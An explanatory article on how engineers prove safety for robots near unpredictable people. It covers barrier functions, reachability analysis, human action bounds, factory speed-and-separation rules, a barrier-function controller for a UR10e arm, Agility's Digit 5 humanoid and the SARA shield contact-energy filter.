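# Safety guarantees for robots and AI agents when nearby people behave unpredictably

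## Safe sets, barrier functions and models of people

A safety guarantee for a robot is a mathematical proof that the robot will avoid a specified outcome, usually a collision, as long as certain assumptions hold. Some assumptions concern the machine, such as that its brakes work and its sensors report distances to within a known error. Others concern the surroundings. When people are nearby, the hardest assumption for engineers to justify is the one about what a person may do next. This assumption is the system's human model. It may be a set of possible actions, a probability distribution over those actions, or a predictor learned from recordings of people.

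Barrier functions and reachability analysis are two widely used methods for proving safety. Both come from control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering machines by feedback. They replace the question of whether a robot will ever hit somebody with a check on the current situation. Neither check can guarantee safety without a model of how people might move.

### A robot and a person in a corridor

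A robot is moving along a straight corridor, and a person ten metres away is walking towards it. The robot can stop, or reverse at speeds up to r. Its designers cannot prove that the two will never touch if they assume nothing about how fast the person moves. A person moving at r plus 100 metres per second would close the gap in a tenth of a second, even if the robot were already reversing at full speed. Better control software cannot help, and neither can a longer starting distance or a faster robot, because the person could always be faster still.

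The designers have to write into the proof that nobody runs at 100 metres per second. They do so with a human action bound, the set of actions they assume the person will stay within. In the corridor, this bound is a single number w, the person's maximum approach speed.

Fraichard (2015), in *Motion Safety with People*, considers a person's reachable set, which contains every position the person could occupy at a given future time. Even with a bound on the person's speed, this set keeps growing as the robot plans further ahead. At 1.6 m/s, a figure from factory safety calculations, a person could be anywhere within 16 metres after ten seconds, and before long the set covers the whole room. A robot that must avoid every position in the set will then find no path. Fraichard concludes that nobody can guarantee absolute safety, meaning no collision ever, among people.

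The argument has a small gap because it considers only paths that the robot fixes in advance. In an endless corridor, a robot that watches the person and reacts can avoid ever being caught if it reverses at least as fast as w. But real corridors end and many robots reverse slowly, so the conclusion still holds for most real buildings.

### Failure sets, safe sets and safety filters

*The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) defines terms that cover most of the field. The state, written x, lists the quantities needed to describe the robot and its surroundings. In the corridor example, these are the gap and, if the robot takes time to brake, its speed. The failure set contains the states that must never occur, such as contact. The safe set contains the states from which the robot can stay out of the failure set as long as people behave as the human model assumes.

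A state can be outside both the failure set and the safe set. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a drone that has hit nothing yet but is flying at an obstacle too fast to turn away. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, computed such states for a small simulated car on a race track. At low speed, the safe positions extend nearly to the track's edge. As the speed rises, the safe area shrinks inward because a faster car needs more room to stop or turn.

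A safe set is useful because it is forward invariant, meaning that a system that starts in the set never leaves it. If a controller has this property on a set that does not overlap the failure set, the system will never fail, and this can be known without simulating an infinite future. It is easy to find some set like this. For example, in a room where nothing else moves, a robot that stands still clear of the furniture is safe forever. But Hsu and colleagues note that some customers may return a robot that never does anything, and they recall early self-driving prototypes that failed to merge onto a moderately busy highway and took the off-ramp instead. Designers want the maximal safe set, which contains every state from which some control strategy can maintain safety, but many practical methods find only part of it.

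A safety filter sits between the software that performs the robot's task and the motors. It checks each proposed action and changes the action only when it would otherwise take the system out of the safe set. The check relies on a fallback policy, a way of acting that the designers already know to be safe, such as full braking. The filter may never apply this policy, but it must keep the policy available at every step. Because the guarantee rests on the filter, the task software needs no proof of its own and can even be a neural network that nobody understands.

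### The barrier condition

A barrier function, h(x), assigns each state a number that is non-negative exactly when the state is in the safe set. The system stays safe as long as h does not fall below zero, so the problem is to decide how fast the controller may let h fall.

Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace the answer to a theorem that Nagumo proved in the 1940s. He showed that a system never leaves the set where h ≥ 0 if and only if ḣ, the rate of change of h, is at least 0 at every point where h = 0 (given that h has a non-zero slope there). The theorem restricts the system only on the boundary, which is an awkward place for a controller to start reacting. Some later work also required ḣ ≥ 0 everywhere inside the set. This is safe but far too strict, because in the corridor the robot and the person could never come any closer than they already are.

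The modern condition lies between the two:

ḣ ≥ −αh

Here α is a positive constant with units of "per second". The general form replaces αh with any strictly increasing function of h that is zero at zero. h may fall quickly when it is large, but the permitted rate of fall shrinks as h does, and at h = 0 the condition becomes Nagumo's. Solving the inequality gives h(t) ≥ h(0)·e^(−αt). With α = 1 per second, h can lose at most about 63% of its value each second, and it never reaches zero. Ames and colleagues point out that the condition also helps the system recover if noise or a modelling error pushes it out of the set. h is then negative, so the right-hand side is positive and the condition forces h back up.

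With a person present, ḣ depends on two choices, the robot's action u and the person's action a. The designers control only the first. So they require that the robot always has some u for which the inequality holds against every a inside the human action bound:

max over u, min over a, of ḣ(x, u, a) ≥ −αh(x)

A function that meets this condition is called a robust barrier function. *A Forward Reachability Perspective on Control Barrier Functions and Discount Factors* (2023) proves that if one exists, the robot can keep the system inside the set under any bounded disturbance. At each control cycle, the filter picks the action that satisfies the condition and is closest to the one the task software proposed. For many machines the condition is linear in u, so the search is a small quadratic program solvable in real time.

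### The corridor in numbers

Let h be the gap beyond some minimum distance. If the robot must keep half a metre away, a gap of 2.5 metres means h = 2. The robot controls its approach speed v, with negative values for retreat. The person approaches at some speed s, which the robot cannot choose but which never exceeds w. The gap shrinks at the sum of the two speeds, so ḣ = −v − s. The worst case is s = w. Putting that into the barrier condition gives −v − w ≥ −αh, or

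v ≤ αh − w

With α = 1 per second, the highest permitted approach speeds are these:

| h (metres beyond the minimum distance) | w = 1.6 m/s | w = 0.8 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.4 m/s | 3.2 m/s |
| 2 | 0.4 m/s | 1.2 m/s |
| 1.6 | 0 (stop) | 0.8 m/s |
| 1 | 0.6 m/s in retreat | 0.2 m/s |
| 0 | 1.6 m/s in retreat | 0.8 m/s in retreat |

At h = 2, halving the person's assumed speed triples the robot's speed. If the person is standing still, a robot that assumes the higher speed moves at a third of the speed the lower assumption would allow, with no gain in safety. This loss of performance from guarding against behaviour that does not occur is called conservatism, and it is the standard complaint about worst-case methods.

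The robot must retreat once h falls below w/α, which is 1.6 metres for the faster person and 0.8 for the slower. A larger α lowers this threshold. With α = 2 per second and w = 1.6 m/s, the robot may still approach at 2.4 m/s when h = 2 metres, and it has to retreat only when h is below 0.8 metres. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) describes the same effect for a real robot arm, where a larger constant lets the arm come closer before the filter intervenes. But no choice of α changes the last row of the table, because at h = 0 the term αh vanishes and the robot has to back away at the full speed w. So the requirement can be met over the whole set h ≥ 0 only if the robot can retreat as fast as the person can advance.

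Real controllers act in steps of length Δt, and v stays fixed during each step. In one step, h can lose at most the fraction αΔt of its value, so the argument still holds if αΔt is below 1, a condition that Hsu and colleagues impose in their general proof. Real robots also cannot change speed instantly. Parma and colleagues therefore build h from the smallest distance predicted to occur while the arm comes to a stop, rather than from the present distance, and subtract a minimum distance of 0.25 metres.

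### The same problem as a game

Reachability analysis starts from the other end. It does not ask for a clever function h. It starts from the failure set and works backwards to every state from which failure is unavoidable. The tool is a recursion that treats the robot and the person as opponents in a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss:

V(x) = min{ g(x), max over u, min over a, of V(f(x, u, a)) }

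The margin g(x) measures how far state x is from failure and is negative inside the failure set. In the corridor, g is h. The function f gives the next state after the robot takes action u and the person takes action a. The value V(x) is the smallest margin that will ever occur if the robot acts as well as possible and the person acts as badly for it as the human action bound allows. The outer "min" ensures that a failure now counts even if every later state is safe. The safe set consists of the states with V(x) ≥ 0. It is the largest possible safe set, because no control strategy can guarantee safety from a state where V(x) is negative.

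Modelling the person as an opponent covers every behaviour inside the bound, including careless and confused behaviour, without assuming that pedestrians want to be hit. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) note in *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* that the order of the two operations makes the model more pessimistic. Because "min over a" is inside "max over u", the opponent picks an action after seeing the robot's. If the robot steps left to let someone pass, the modelled person may step to the same side at the same instant.

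Computing V means setting it equal to g at some final time and applying the recursion backwards, one step at a time. This is easy to do by hand for the corridor. We assume that each step lasts one second and that the robot can retreat at up to r = 1 m/s. The robot's best action is always to retreat at full speed, and the person's worst action is always to advance at w.

- With w = 0.8, the gap grows by 0.2 metres per step under best play. The smallest margin is the present one, V = h, and every state with h ≥ 0 is safe.
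- With w = 1.6, the gap shrinks by 0.6 metres per step. After one step back V = h − 0.6, after five V = h − 3, and so on without end. A start at h = 3 survives five seconds. In the limit no state survives, and the safe set is empty.

The second result shows that when the robot cannot retreat at w, no safe set exists, so replacing h with another function would not help. The barrier condition showed only that this particular h fails at the boundary.

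### How the two methods relate

The value function V is a barrier function. Hsu and colleagues state this for the case where V has a continuous slope, and Oh and colleagues prove a version for systems that move in discrete steps under worst-case disturbances. This holds because, from any safe state, the best robot action keeps V from falling, so V cannot fall faster than a barrier condition permits. Any other function that satisfies the barrier inequality is also valid, but most such functions describe a safe set smaller than the maximal one.

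The choice between the methods then depends largely on the work each one takes. The recursion can be applied without special insight, but computing it on a grid takes time and memory that grow exponentially with the number of state variables, and Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at about six. A barrier function takes very little computation to evaluate, but it is hard to find because there is no general recipe, and Wang and colleagues note that limits on what the motors can do make the search harder. In the corridor example, h works for a robot that can reverse at any speed but fails for one that cannot.

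The methods also intervene differently. A filter built directly on V can leave the task software alone until the last moment and then override it completely. This interferes least in principle, but it tends to make the robot jerk back and forth near the edge of the safe set. A barrier filter slows the robot gradually. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control*, combined the two by altering the game so that its value function obeys a barrier-style limit on how fast it can decrease. Oh and colleagues pursued the same aim with machine learning. They ran 50 trials on a simulated four-legged robot, facing disturbances that a second program had learned to make as harmful as possible. Their barrier-type filter kept the robot safe in every trial, compared with 38% of trials for a last-moment switching filter and 16% with no filter. These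 results are encouraging for smooth intervention, but they don't guarantee safety, because the mathematical guarantee applies to the exact value function and the robot used a learned approximation.

### When the robot cannot retreat

A robot that has a wall behind it, or that reverses slowly, has no safe set in the corridor. Its designers can still prove a weaker guarantee called passive safety, in keeping with Fraichard's motto, "Better guarantee less than guarantee nothing". Passive safety means that the robot is never moving when contact occurs, so a collision can happen only if a person walks into it while it is at rest.

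The designers have changed the failure set from all states with contact to only those in which there is contact while the robot is moving. Standing still is therefore a fallback state, in which the system counts as safe whatever the person does. The designers must still ensure that the robot can always stop in time.

This still takes a human action bound, because braking takes time and the person keeps walking meanwhile. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, worked out the required distance and checked the proof by computer with a theorem prover. Their obstacles may move in any direction and change velocity at will, up to a known top speed w. The robot, travelling at speed v, may accelerate only if the gap exceeds

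v²/2b + w·v/b + (A/b + 1)·(Aε²/2 + ε(v + w))

where b is its braking deceleration, A its maximum acceleration and ε the longest time between two control decisions. The first term is the robot's own braking distance. The second is how far the person can walk while the robot brakes. The last covers the delay: for up to ε seconds the robot may be speeding up before it can reconsider, and it must then shed the extra speed. If the gap is too small, the robot brakes, which the earlier checks have already shown to be safe.

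For example, a robot moving at 1 m/s that brakes at 2 m/s², accelerates at 1 m/s² and decides ten times a second needs about 1.45 metres of separation from a person who may approach at up to 1.6 m/s. If the person's maximum speed is assumed to be 0.8 m/s, it needs about 0.93 metres. These distances are modest and the robot never has to reverse, so passive safety is easier to guarantee than the original promise.

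Passive safety is also weak. Mitsch and colleagues note that a passively safe robot may stop where a person can no longer avoid it, such as just around a blind corner. A car that stops in a motorway lane meets the definition but is still a hazard. Under their stronger notion, passive friendly safety, the robot must also leave enough room for the person to stop. This adds w²/2c + τw to the required gap, where c is the person's minimum deceleration and τ is their longest reaction time. With c = 2 m/s², τ = 0.5 s and w = 1.6 m/s, the addition is 1.44 metres, which roughly doubles the total distance.

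The designers also now assume more about the person, namely that they notice the robot and try to stop. Fraichard makes a similar assumption when he argues that no collisions would occur if every moving thing kept to passive safety, and that people can reasonably be expected to try to do so. This is plausible for an adult who is looking ahead, but much less so for a toddler or someone carrying a sofa while walking backwards.

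### What a smaller bound buys

The corridor example suggests that a robot performs better under a narrower bound on human actions, which assumes more about what people might do. The general statement is easy to prove. If every action in a narrow bound also belongs to a wide one, then every state that is safe under the wide bound is safe under the narrow one.

The proof starts with any state that is safe under the wide bound. By definition, the robot has a control strategy that avoids the failure set against every sequence of human actions the wide bound allows. These include every sequence the narrow bound allows, so the same strategy works against those, and the state is also safe under the narrow bound.

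Shrinking the bound can thus only enlarge the safe set or leave it unchanged. In the corridor, for a robot that retreats at 1 m/s, the safe set stays empty when w is cut from 1.6 to 1.4. Cutting w to 0.8 expands the set to every state with h ≥ 0. A further cut to 0.4 leaves the set unchanged, although the robot can drive faster inside it under the barrier filter. The benefit of a better human model can therefore appear suddenly, and it depends on what the robot can do.

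With the narrow bound, the guarantee no longer covers people who approach faster than that bound. Suppose the designers choose w = 0.8 m/s and α = 1 per second, the person approaches at 1.6 m/s, and the robot can reverse as fast as its filter requires. At h = 2 m the filter lets the robot drive at 1.2 m/s, so the closing speed is 2.8 m/s, although the condition permits only 2 m/s. If the robot always drives at the highest speed its filter allows, then ḣ = −h − 0.8, and h reaches zero after about 1.25 seconds. With a bound of 1.6 m/s, ḣ = −h, and h never reaches zero.

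The failure here is only partial. Once h is negative, the filter makes the robot reverse harder, and h levels off at −0.8 metres, where the robot retreats at 1.6 m/s and matches the person's speed. If the minimum distance was a metre, the robot never touches the person. But that depends on a lucky choice of margin and the robot's ability to reverse quickly, and the proof doesn't guarantee it. Hsu and colleagues compare such assumptions to an operational design domain, the self-driving industry's term for the conditions in which a vehicle must work correctly. The behaviour of nearby people is one of those conditions. It can be harder to anticipate than heavy rain, which can be forecast, because a person who is about to exceed the assumed limits may look like anybody else.

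### Kinds of human model

Designers have tried several ways to specify what a person might do. These methods differ in how much behaviour they rule out and in the evidence for ruling it out.

The most cautious model of people allows for any physically possible motion, such as any velocity up to a top walking speed. It supports a worst-case guarantee, which is a proof that the robot is safe for every human behaviour within the model's limits. Hsu and colleagues report that this approach often causes the "freezing robot" problem, in which the robot stays where it is because it finds no action it can prove safe.

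A second kind of model allows for any reasonable behaviour, such as anything that traffic rules permit. Its bound on behaviour is tighter because it assumes that people follow norms, which they usually do.

A third replaces the bound with a probability distribution over actions and supports a guarantee that the chance of ever entering the failure set is at most some small δ, provided that people behave according to the distribution. If δ is zero and the distribution gives some weight to every action in the bound, this is the same as the worst-case guarantee. If δ is greater than zero, collisions can happen even when every assumption is true.

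A fourth approach starts from a predictor of human motion and surrounds each prediction with an error margin measured from data. The margin's quality is measured by its coverage, the share of cases in which the person's actual behaviour falls inside the predicted region.

The fifth infers a person's intention, such as wanting to cross the road, and narrows the bound to the actions that fit it. Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues (2019), in *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion*, warn that a robot that starts with the wrong beliefs about a person may confidently plan unsafe motions. Their compromise keeps every sufficiently likely action and treats them all as equally possible. Hu (2026), in *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference*, builds the robot's changing beliefs into the reachability game.

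The last three kinds rely on observations of people, and people react to robots. Someone walking past may slow down to stare at the robot, or learn that it always gives way and start cutting in front of it. Such an interaction-driven shift, a change in people's behaviour that the robot's own behaviour causes, can make earlier data a poor guide to how people behave now. A bound on walking speed still holds after the shift as long as nobody starts to run.

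## Factory robots that stop before a worker can reach them

Factory safety engineers often use a simple human action bound. They assume that a worker may do anything, in any direction and without warning, but will approach the robot no faster than a brisk walk, usually taken as 1.6 m/s (just under 6 km/h).

A robot arm on a fixed base cannot keep retreating from someone who keeps approaching, so its designers use stopping as the fallback. In a method called speed and separation monitoring, sensors track the distance to the nearest person, and the controller lowers the arm's speed limit as that person gets closer, so that the arm can always stop before they reach it. The worker can then touch the stationary arm safely.

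*Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* lists stopping before a worker can reach the robot as one of four kinds of human-robot collaboration in ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). In the other three, the arm halts while somebody is in its workspace, a worker guides it by hand, or it may touch people but only gently. Parma and colleagues report that ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, recently absorbed the specification, although ISO's summary of the 2025 edition still describes the two documents as complementary.

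According to ISO (2025), ISO 10218-2:2025 does not apply to household products or to places open to the public, and it covers intended use and misuse that the installer can reasonably foresee. The calculation therefore assumes an adult at work, which matters for the 1.6 m/s figure.

### How fast the arm may move

Suppose the arm moves towards a worker at speed v, and the worker walks towards the arm at speed w. They start a distance d apart, and the designers want at least C between them when the arm has stopped. The brakes act after a reaction time T and then slow the arm at a constant rate a.

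As with the ground robots of Mitsch and colleagues, the gap has to cover the robot's braking distance, v²/2a, and the worker's walk in the meantime, wv/a. The reaction time adds (v + w)T. The arm's speed is acceptable if

d − (v + w)T − v²/2a − wv/a ≥ C

This is a quadratic inequality in v, and solving it gives the highest permitted speed:

v ≤ √(w² + (aT)² + 2a(d − C)) − aT − w

Parma and colleagues treat this formula as the classical rule and set C = 0.25 m, T = 0.15 s, a = 2.5 m/s² and w = 1.6 m/s. The table shows the resulting limits and those for a slower walker and a slow jogger (2.8 m/s).

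| Distance to the worker | w = 0.8 m/s | w = 1.6 m/s | w = 2.8 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 2.64 m/s | 2.08 m/s | 1.49 m/s |
| 2 m | 1.91 m/s | 1.41 m/s | 0.92 m/s |
| 1 m | 0.95 m/s | 0.56 m/s | 0.25 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0.25 m/s | 0.01 m/s | stop |

The limit reaches zero at a distance of C + wT, which is 0.49 metres for the 1.6 m/s worker. At that distance, the worker can reduce the separation to the minimum gap before the brakes act.

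Most of the required distance allows for the worker's movement. When the worker is one metre away, the arm's speed limit is 0.56 m/s. At that speed it needs about 0.38 seconds to stop and travels 15 centimetres in that time, while the worker covers 60. Even so, better brakes help nearly as much as a slower worker, and engineers can test brakes but not how fast a worker will walk. Doubling the braking rate raises the limit to 0.91 m/s, and halving the assumed walking speed raises it to 0.95 m/s.

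The arm is therefore passively safe with a margin, meaning that the gap never falls below C while the arm is moving, as long as the sensors and brakes work as specified and nobody approaches faster than w.

### Running, falling and reaching

People can move faster than a walking speed of 1.6 m/s. Suppose a worker two metres away breaks into a slow jog at 2.8 m/s just as the arm is approaching at its limit of 1.41 m/s. Even if the arm brakes as hard as it can, it hits the worker after about half a second, still moving at 0.5 m/s.

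The minimum distance C gives some protection here, because a worker who is slightly too fast uses up some of those 25 centimetres before touching anything. It allows for less excess speed when the arm is moving faster, because the arm then takes longer to stop. At one metre, the worker would have to exceed about 2.3 m/s to touch an arm that is still moving. At two metres, where the arm is allowed to go faster, 1.95 m/s is enough.

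People also fall. If a person 1.7 metres tall tips over from the feet like a rigid pole, the horizontal speed of the head peaks at two-thirds of √(gL), or about 2.7 m/s, where g is gravitational acceleration and L is the person's height. The head is then 1.1 metres above the floor, about the height at which many robot arms work. A real person who trips will bend and throw out their hands, so this estimate is rough, but it is well above 1.6 m/s.

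A hand that shoots forward half a metre in a quarter of a second averages 2 m/s, and if the person is also walking, the two speeds add up. But arm length limits how far a person can reach, so designers can cover a reach completely by adding an arm's length to C, whereas the extra distance needed for a runner grows with the time the robot takes to stop. If C is 0.25 metres and somebody walking at the full 1.6 m/s lunges half a metre, the lunge covers twice the distance that C allows.

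These calculations use body size and simple physics, and do not show how often workers run or fall near robots. They do show that 1.6 m/s describes how adults normally behave at work, although the proof treats it as a physical limit. Training and a rule against running can help keep factory workers within that speed, but a robot in a primary school would not have those safeguards.

Designers could instead raise w, the assumed human speed. Raising it enough to cover a jogger would cut the robot's permitted speed at one metre from 0.56 to 0.25 m/s, even around people standing still. Much of the research, however, tries to let robots move faster, because factories already find them too slow under the 1.6 m/s rule.

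### Watching how the worker actually moves

Parma and colleagues measured how much the classical rule slows a robot. They simulated a UR10e, a common industrial arm made by Universal Robots, repeating a pick-and-place task for 15,000 seconds (a little over four hours) near a worker whose movements came from a recording. Under the classical rule, the arm averaged 15% of its planned speed and completed the task 41 times.

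Their alternative uses the worker's measured motion. Cameras and radar can now track a person in real time, and certified systems have begun to reach the market. The software takes the worker's current speed and acceleration, assumes the acceleration stays constant, and calculates the predicted stopping gap on which the team's barrier function is based. If the worker is standing still or walking away, the arm can keep working.

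The team tried this function in two controllers. One makes the smallest possible change to the arm's planned motion whenever the barrier condition requires it. The other can also slow the arm along its planned path and limits how far each joint may stray from that path.

| Controller | Laps | Target points reached | Average share of planned speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical rule | 41 | 100% | 0.15 |
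| Barrier function, smallest change | 994 | 62.91% | not applicable |
| Barrier function, can slow along its path | 789 | 92.91% | 0.81 |

The 994 laps are less impressive than they look, because the arm dodged so widely that it missed more than a third of its target points and swung into the operator's own workspace. The slowing controller is more useful, and it also cut the average distance from the planned path by 63%, from 3.8 to 1.4 centimetres.

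The arm gets far more done, but the experiment does not show how much of the gain comes from measuring the worker. The classical controller assumed a fixed walking speed and also had to stay exactly on its path, so it could only slow down or wait, while both barrier controllers could move the arm aside. Running the classical controller with the worker's measured speed, or a barrier controller with an assumed speed of 1.6 m/s, would have separated the two effects. Average speed does not fully explain the lap counts either. If laps rose in proportion to speed, 789 laps at 0.81 would correspond to about 146 at 0.15, but the classical controller finished only 41.

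The team then ran the two barrier controllers on a real UR10e hanging from a ceiling. A camera followed 18 points on the operator's body, and a radar sensor checked the operator's position. The slowing controller stayed within 1.1 centimetres of its path on average, compared with 2.3 centimetres for the other. The software has two milliseconds to find each new command, and it failed in 0.0004% of cycles. When that happened, the arm repeated its previous command. At that rate, the software would fail about 30 times in 15,000 seconds.

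### Does the guarantee survive?

The three performance measures do not include how often the gap fell below its minimum, and there is reason to worry about it. Under the classical rule, w is an upper limit, and the proof covers any movement that stays below it. Assuming constant acceleration replaces that limit with a single predicted movement, which people regularly depart from when they start walking.

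Suppose a worker is standing still one metre from the arm. The worker is forecast to stay there, so the arm may approach at up to 1.6 m/s (the match with the usual walking speed is a coincidence). The worker then steps towards the arm, accelerating at 2 m/s², and the arm brakes as soon as its normal reaction time has passed. Unless the arm dodges, they touch 0.56 seconds after the step begins, with the arm still moving at nearly 0.6 m/s. The worker is then moving at only 1.1 m/s and has never broken the 1.6 m/s walking-speed limit. Under the classical rule, the arm would have started at 0.56 m/s and stopped with 70 centimetres to spare.

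Parma and colleagues acknowledge that human motion is jerky but argue that this should not matter. They say braking takes so little time that the minimum distance C can cover the forecast error, and the software updates its forecast 500 times a second, so errors do not build up.

The argument about C holds at low speeds. If the forecast acceleration is wrong by e, the forecast position is wrong by ½et² after t seconds. When the arm can stop in 0.38 seconds, a 25-centimetre buffer covers an error of about 3.5 m/s², which is a very sudden start. In the example above, the arm needs 0.79 seconds, and the same buffer covers only 0.8 m/s². The frequent updates help detect the error early, but the arm still needs the full braking time afterwards.

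In the team's real-world test, the barrier value became negative when the operator moved quickly towards the arm, and at times the arm was still moving towards the operator because its motors could not reverse immediately. A negative value means that the predicted gap is below 25 centimetres, not that there has been a collision, and the controller was already braking or turning away. But a barrier function is meant to keep that value from going negative. The team calls the state potentially hazardous and suggests a larger C, which would lose some of the speed they gained. Their conclusion that the method "mathematically guarantees safety" is true only for people whose acceleration stays constant while the arm stops.

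Measuring people's speed is safer than assuming the fixed figure when somebody is already moving faster than that figure. If they are running at 2.8 m/s, for example, a system that measures their speed will allow for it. But its forecast fails when people change what they are doing.

Designers could combine the two by starting from the worker's measured speed and assuming the worker could accelerate at any rate up to a stated maximum. This restores a worst-case guarantee, provided someone shows that workers never accelerate faster than that. With a maximum of 2 m/s², the arm could approach a stationary worker one metre away at about 1.1 m/s, nearly twice the classical limit.

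### When stopping means falling over

Everything so far assumes that the arm is safe once it has stopped, which is reasonable for a machine bolted to the floor. A two-legged robot stays upright by constantly adjusting its balance, and if its motors lose power it can fall on whatever is next to it. Standing still is therefore not a true fallback state for this kind of robot, because it can stand only while its computer, sensors and motors keep working.

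The American company Agility Robotics ran into this problem with Digit, its humanoid warehouse robot. The company's *Built for the Real World* recounts that an early version had only a remote emergency stop. Engineers then added a safety controller outside the robot, but this created a new hazard because Digit would fall if communication with the controller failed.

The engineers responded by adding a separate onboard safety computer that can step in when the main software makes a bad decision. They also added a category 1 stop. According to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*, this keeps the motors powered after someone presses the emergency switch, until the robot can come to rest without toppling. Agility still did not consider this enough to protect people nearby, and it kept every Digit in the field behind physical barriers.

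Agility's next model, Digit 5, is supposed to work without barriers. The company presented it on 15 September in *Agility Unveils Digit 5 Humanoid Robot Built for Cooperatively Safe Work* (2026). Agility uses "cooperatively safe" to mean that a robot shares a space with people at a safe distance and without barriers. The aim is still to keep the robot and people apart, as it is for the factory arm.

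Pearl (2026), in *New Humanoid Worker Bot Seems to Cower When It Encounters Humans*, quotes the company as saying that Digit 5 reacts to people by "autonomously avoiding, stopping or assuming a seated position". Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) adds that the robot gives visible and audible warnings before it moves. Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, describes a promotional video from the company in which a person comes round a corner and the robot drops to its knees. This movement makes engineering sense, although the headlines joke about fear and cowering, because a robot close to the floor has less far to fall. If the low posture is also stable with the motors off, it is a real fallback state.

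The robot takes time to lower itself, though, and the person keeps walking. Digit 5 is nearly 1.8 metres tall and weighs 284 pounds (129 kilograms) (Koetsier, 2026, *Agility Launches Digit 5*). If it tips over, it can hit anyone within about 1.8 metres. Suppose, as a guess for illustration, that it needs two seconds to notice a person and lower itself. Someone walking at 1.6 m/s covers 3.2 metres in that time, so the robot would have to begin when they were still five metres away. By comparison, the factory arm can keep working at low speed until the worker is half a metre away.

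Stopping in time is hard at a blind corner, where a robot may not detect a person until they are two metres away. Sensors elsewhere in the building could help, and Koetsier (2026), in *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One*, reports that Agility is working with FORT Robotics to give Digit information from beyond its own sensors. FORT also supplies a pendant that lets a supervisor stop a robot at once, which is a useful backup but works only if the supervisor sees the danger in time.

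The system also has to recognise people, which Digit 5 does with AI software running on an Nvidia computer. Any guarantee about distance therefore depends on how often that software fails to detect someone. Agility says developers should measure such failures and keep monitoring for them after deployment, but it gives no detection rate in its account.

There is little evidence from outside the company. Pearl reports that an earlier Digit apparently passed a safety test in November 2025 that Agility described as "OSHA-recognized", referring to the US workplace safety regulator. Neither Pearl nor Claims Journal reports an independent test of Digit 5, or says how long the robot takes to sit down and at what distance it starts. Agility also cites more than 65,000 hours of operation, which is decent evidence that the machines can do warehouse work. But earlier models accumulated those hours behind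 barriers, so they are very weak evidence of what happens when someone walks up to one. The first customers will get Digit 5 in mid-2027.

There is no finished safety standard to test it against either. ISO 10218-2:2025 does not cover the hazards of a robot moving on a mobile platform. ISO 25785-1 will set safety requirements for industrial mobile robots that have to balance actively. Before the launch of Digit 5, Agility, which is helping to write that standard, described it as still in preparation. In October 2026, Koetsier reported in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* that the rules for humanoids without fences were far from ready, although manufacturers expected to remove the fences within 18 months. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) found in a review of 121 studies that research has also been slow to adopt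 safety standards.

Agility chose to start in factories partly because it could make assumptions about the people there and check those assumptions. It hopes to expand to shops, hospitals and eventually homes, and accepts that it will need much stronger evidence for these settings. Erikk Cass of the data company iMerit, cited by Koetsier, describes homes as having children, pets, clutter and half-hidden objects. A walking-speed limit based on workplace rules would need a new justification there.

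## A robot arm allowed to touch people, but not hard enough to injure

A robot arm that must stop before anyone can reach it spends much of its time stopped if a person works at the same table. Power and force limiting lets the arm keep moving near people, as long as any contact would stay below a limit on force, pressure or energy.

Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024) developed a safety filter of this kind, SARA shield, at the Technical University of Munich and describe it in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*. They keep the 1.6 m/s human action bound used for stopping arms and apply it to every part of the body. They narrow the failure set from every contact with a moving arm to contacts in which the arm carries more kinetic energy than a limit for the body part it touches.

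### One control cycle

The task software proposes where the arm should go. About every six milliseconds, SARA shield takes the next short step of that motion and adds a braking manoeuvre that would stop the arm along the same path. It checks the combined motion before the arm carries out any of it.

A motion-tracking system tracks the worker's hands, arms, torso and head. The software uses their positions to compute everywhere each body part could be until the robot arm stops, allowing for measurement error and delay. It encloses the body parts and the robot arm's links in capsules (cylinders with rounded ends), because a computer can quickly check whether two capsules overlap. If none of the worker's capsules overlaps any of the robot's, the two cannot touch before the robot arm stops.

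The software looks ahead only until the arm would finish braking, so the person's reachable set stays small. If the arm needs 0.3 seconds to stop, a hand can travel at most 48 centimetres in that time.

Where capsules overlap, the software works out whether the arm could clamp the body part or would only knock it away, and compares the arm's kinetic energy with the limit for that kind of contact. If the whole motion passes, the arm carries out the first step and the cycle repeats. Otherwise, the arm follows the last braking manoeuvre that passed.

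Suppose a worker's hand could reach the path of a blunt gripper. The team's test robot had an effective mass of 4.26 kg at the gripper, which is how heavy the arm feels to whatever it hits. The limit for a hand is 0.49 joules, so from ½mv² the gripper may move at up to about 0.48 m/s, whereas the stopping rule would require it to be at rest.

### Why the task software needs no proof

In *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, Thumm and Althoff (2022) proved by induction that an earlier version, which ruled out contact with a moving arm, can always stop the arm safely. The arm starts at rest, which is safe. Suppose that at some later step it has a verified braking manoeuvre available. If the next proposed motion passes the check, it comes with a verified braking manoeuvre of its own. If the motion fails, the arm uses the manoeuvre it already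 has. Either way, the arm can still stop safely at the following step, and so at every step after that.

The proposals can therefore come from any software. In the earlier version, they came from a neural network trained by trial and error, which might pick a new target five times a second while the filter ran 250 times a second. *VLPSA* (2026) applies a filter in the same way, without retraining, to vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. However, it aims to avoid collisions, and *X-Safe* (2026) warns that correcting actions with reachability analysis can make close-range work difficult. SARA shield reduces that difficulty by allowing some contact.

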